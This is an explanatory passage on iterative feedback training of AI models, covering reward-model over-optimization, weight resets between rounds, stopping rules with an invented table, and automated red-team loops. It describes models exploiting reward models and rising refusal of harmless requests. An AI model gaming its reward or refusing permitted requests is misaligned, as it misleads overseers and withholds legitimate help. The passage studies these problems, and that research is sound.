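Later rounds of feedback help less partly because fewer failures remain to fix. Suppose a model draws bad hands in 40% of pictures and each round of training removes half of the remaining failures. The rate falls to 20%, then 10%, then 5%, so the third round removes only a quarter as many failures as the first. The failures also take more work to find. Raters who look at 1,000 pictures will see about 400 with bad hands before the first round and 100 before the third.

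Real failures also differ in how common and how complex they are, and the common, simple ones tend to be fixed first. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, workers fooled the updated classifier less and less often over the rounds, while the grammar of their sentences became more complex. Neither their success rate nor their grammar changed much against the classifier that wasn't updated.

Old judgements also become less informative as the model improves. Once a model reliably draws five fingers, comparisons between five-fingered and six-fingered hands don't help it put the thumb on the correct side. The usual argument for collecting fresh judgements in every round is that a reward model trained only on old mistakes can't reliably score new ones.

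Wolf and colleagues tested several possible answers. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. In each of four rounds, a small language model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large reward model chose the better response in each pair. The team trained a small reward model on those choices, then trained the language model to score highly on it.

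Further rounds of feedback reduced over-optimization of the reward model. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance, because the reward model had been trained on answers like the ones it was now scoring. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

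The best method added each round's new comparisons to all the earlier ones, so the last reward model was trained on 4,000. Using only the newest 1,000, or 1,000 drawn from all the rounds, worked less well. Old comparisons are evidently worth keeping, though much of the advantage may come from having more data. The main experiments did not test collecting all 4,000 comparisons in one round, which would have shown how much repeating the rounds contributed.

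The best method also returned the language model to its original, supervised version before each round. When the team continued from the latest version instead, the model over-optimized in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had also made its answers less varied, which left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to choose from. As a compromise, the team tried starting each round from weights partway between the previous starting point and the latest model:

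$$\theta_{\text{start}}^{(k)}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}}^{(k-1)}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}^{(k-1)}.$$

With $\eta$ at 0.5, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 during one round would start the next at 0.4. This version improved steadily, but it couldn't fix runs that had already gone badly wrong.

Errors therefore seem to accumulate mainly when a round starts from a damaged model. Starting afresh avoids this, but the developer then has to teach the model every earlier repair again. *ReSI* and Yang and colleagues' method both build on the latest version, though *ReSI* at least has a gate to keep a damaged version from becoming the next starting point. Wolf and colleagues' language model had only 410 million parameters, and their judge gave a single overall score, so gains could flatten at a quite different point for a large model with several named faults.

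### When to stop

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the reward model's score usually keeps rising after the true quality of the outputs has begun to fall. A developer who waited for the score to level off would therefore stop training too late.

A sound rule for when to stop needs a judge that played no part in the training and limits that the developer sets in advance. In this invented example, people judge every version of the model on new prompts. The developer wants each round to cut the rate of bad answers by at least two percentage points, and will let the refusal rate on harmless requests rise by at most three points.

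| Version (invented figures) | Bad answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 4% |
| After round 1 | 22% | 5% |
| After round 2 | 14% | 6% |
| After round 3 | 11% | 8% |
| After round 4 | 10% | 11% |

Refusals are four points higher after round 3 than in the original model, so the developer should keep the version from round 2. A developer who compared each version only with the one before would never see a rise of more than three points. They would accept round 3 and stop at round 4 only because the gain had become too small, and by then refusals would have doubled. *Safin-1.5* uses the original model as the gate's baseline so that small losses can't add up from round to round.

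The test also has to grow as the gains shrink. If a share $d$ of the answers change between right and wrong, a net gain of $g$ stands out from chance at the usual 5% level when the number of prompts is about

$$N\approx\frac{3.84\,d}{g^2}.$$

If a tenth of the answers change, detecting a five-point gain takes about 154 prompts, a two-point gain 960 and a one-point gain 3,840. Even then, a real gain of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time. A developer with 200 prompts can recognise a good first round but is unlikely to be able to tell whether the fourth had any effect. Reusing the same prompts to choose among candidates makes the results less reliable, so it is safer to keep a separate set for one final test after the last round.

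A round may also bring no gain because the search has stopped producing useful repairs, even though the model still has many faults. According to Zheng and colleagues, the loop ended for all four of their models because no further candidate passed the gate. The attacks may have exposed too few faults, the training methods may not have worked, or every repair may have had too many side effects, and each of these problems calls for a different response. DeepSeek may simply have reached the round limit, since its three accepted rounds equal the default in the paper's appendix. Before stopping, a developer should have someone attack the model in a way that the earlier rounds didn't include. When Zheng and colleagues did this with X-Teaming, between 17% and 43% of the attacks still succeeded.
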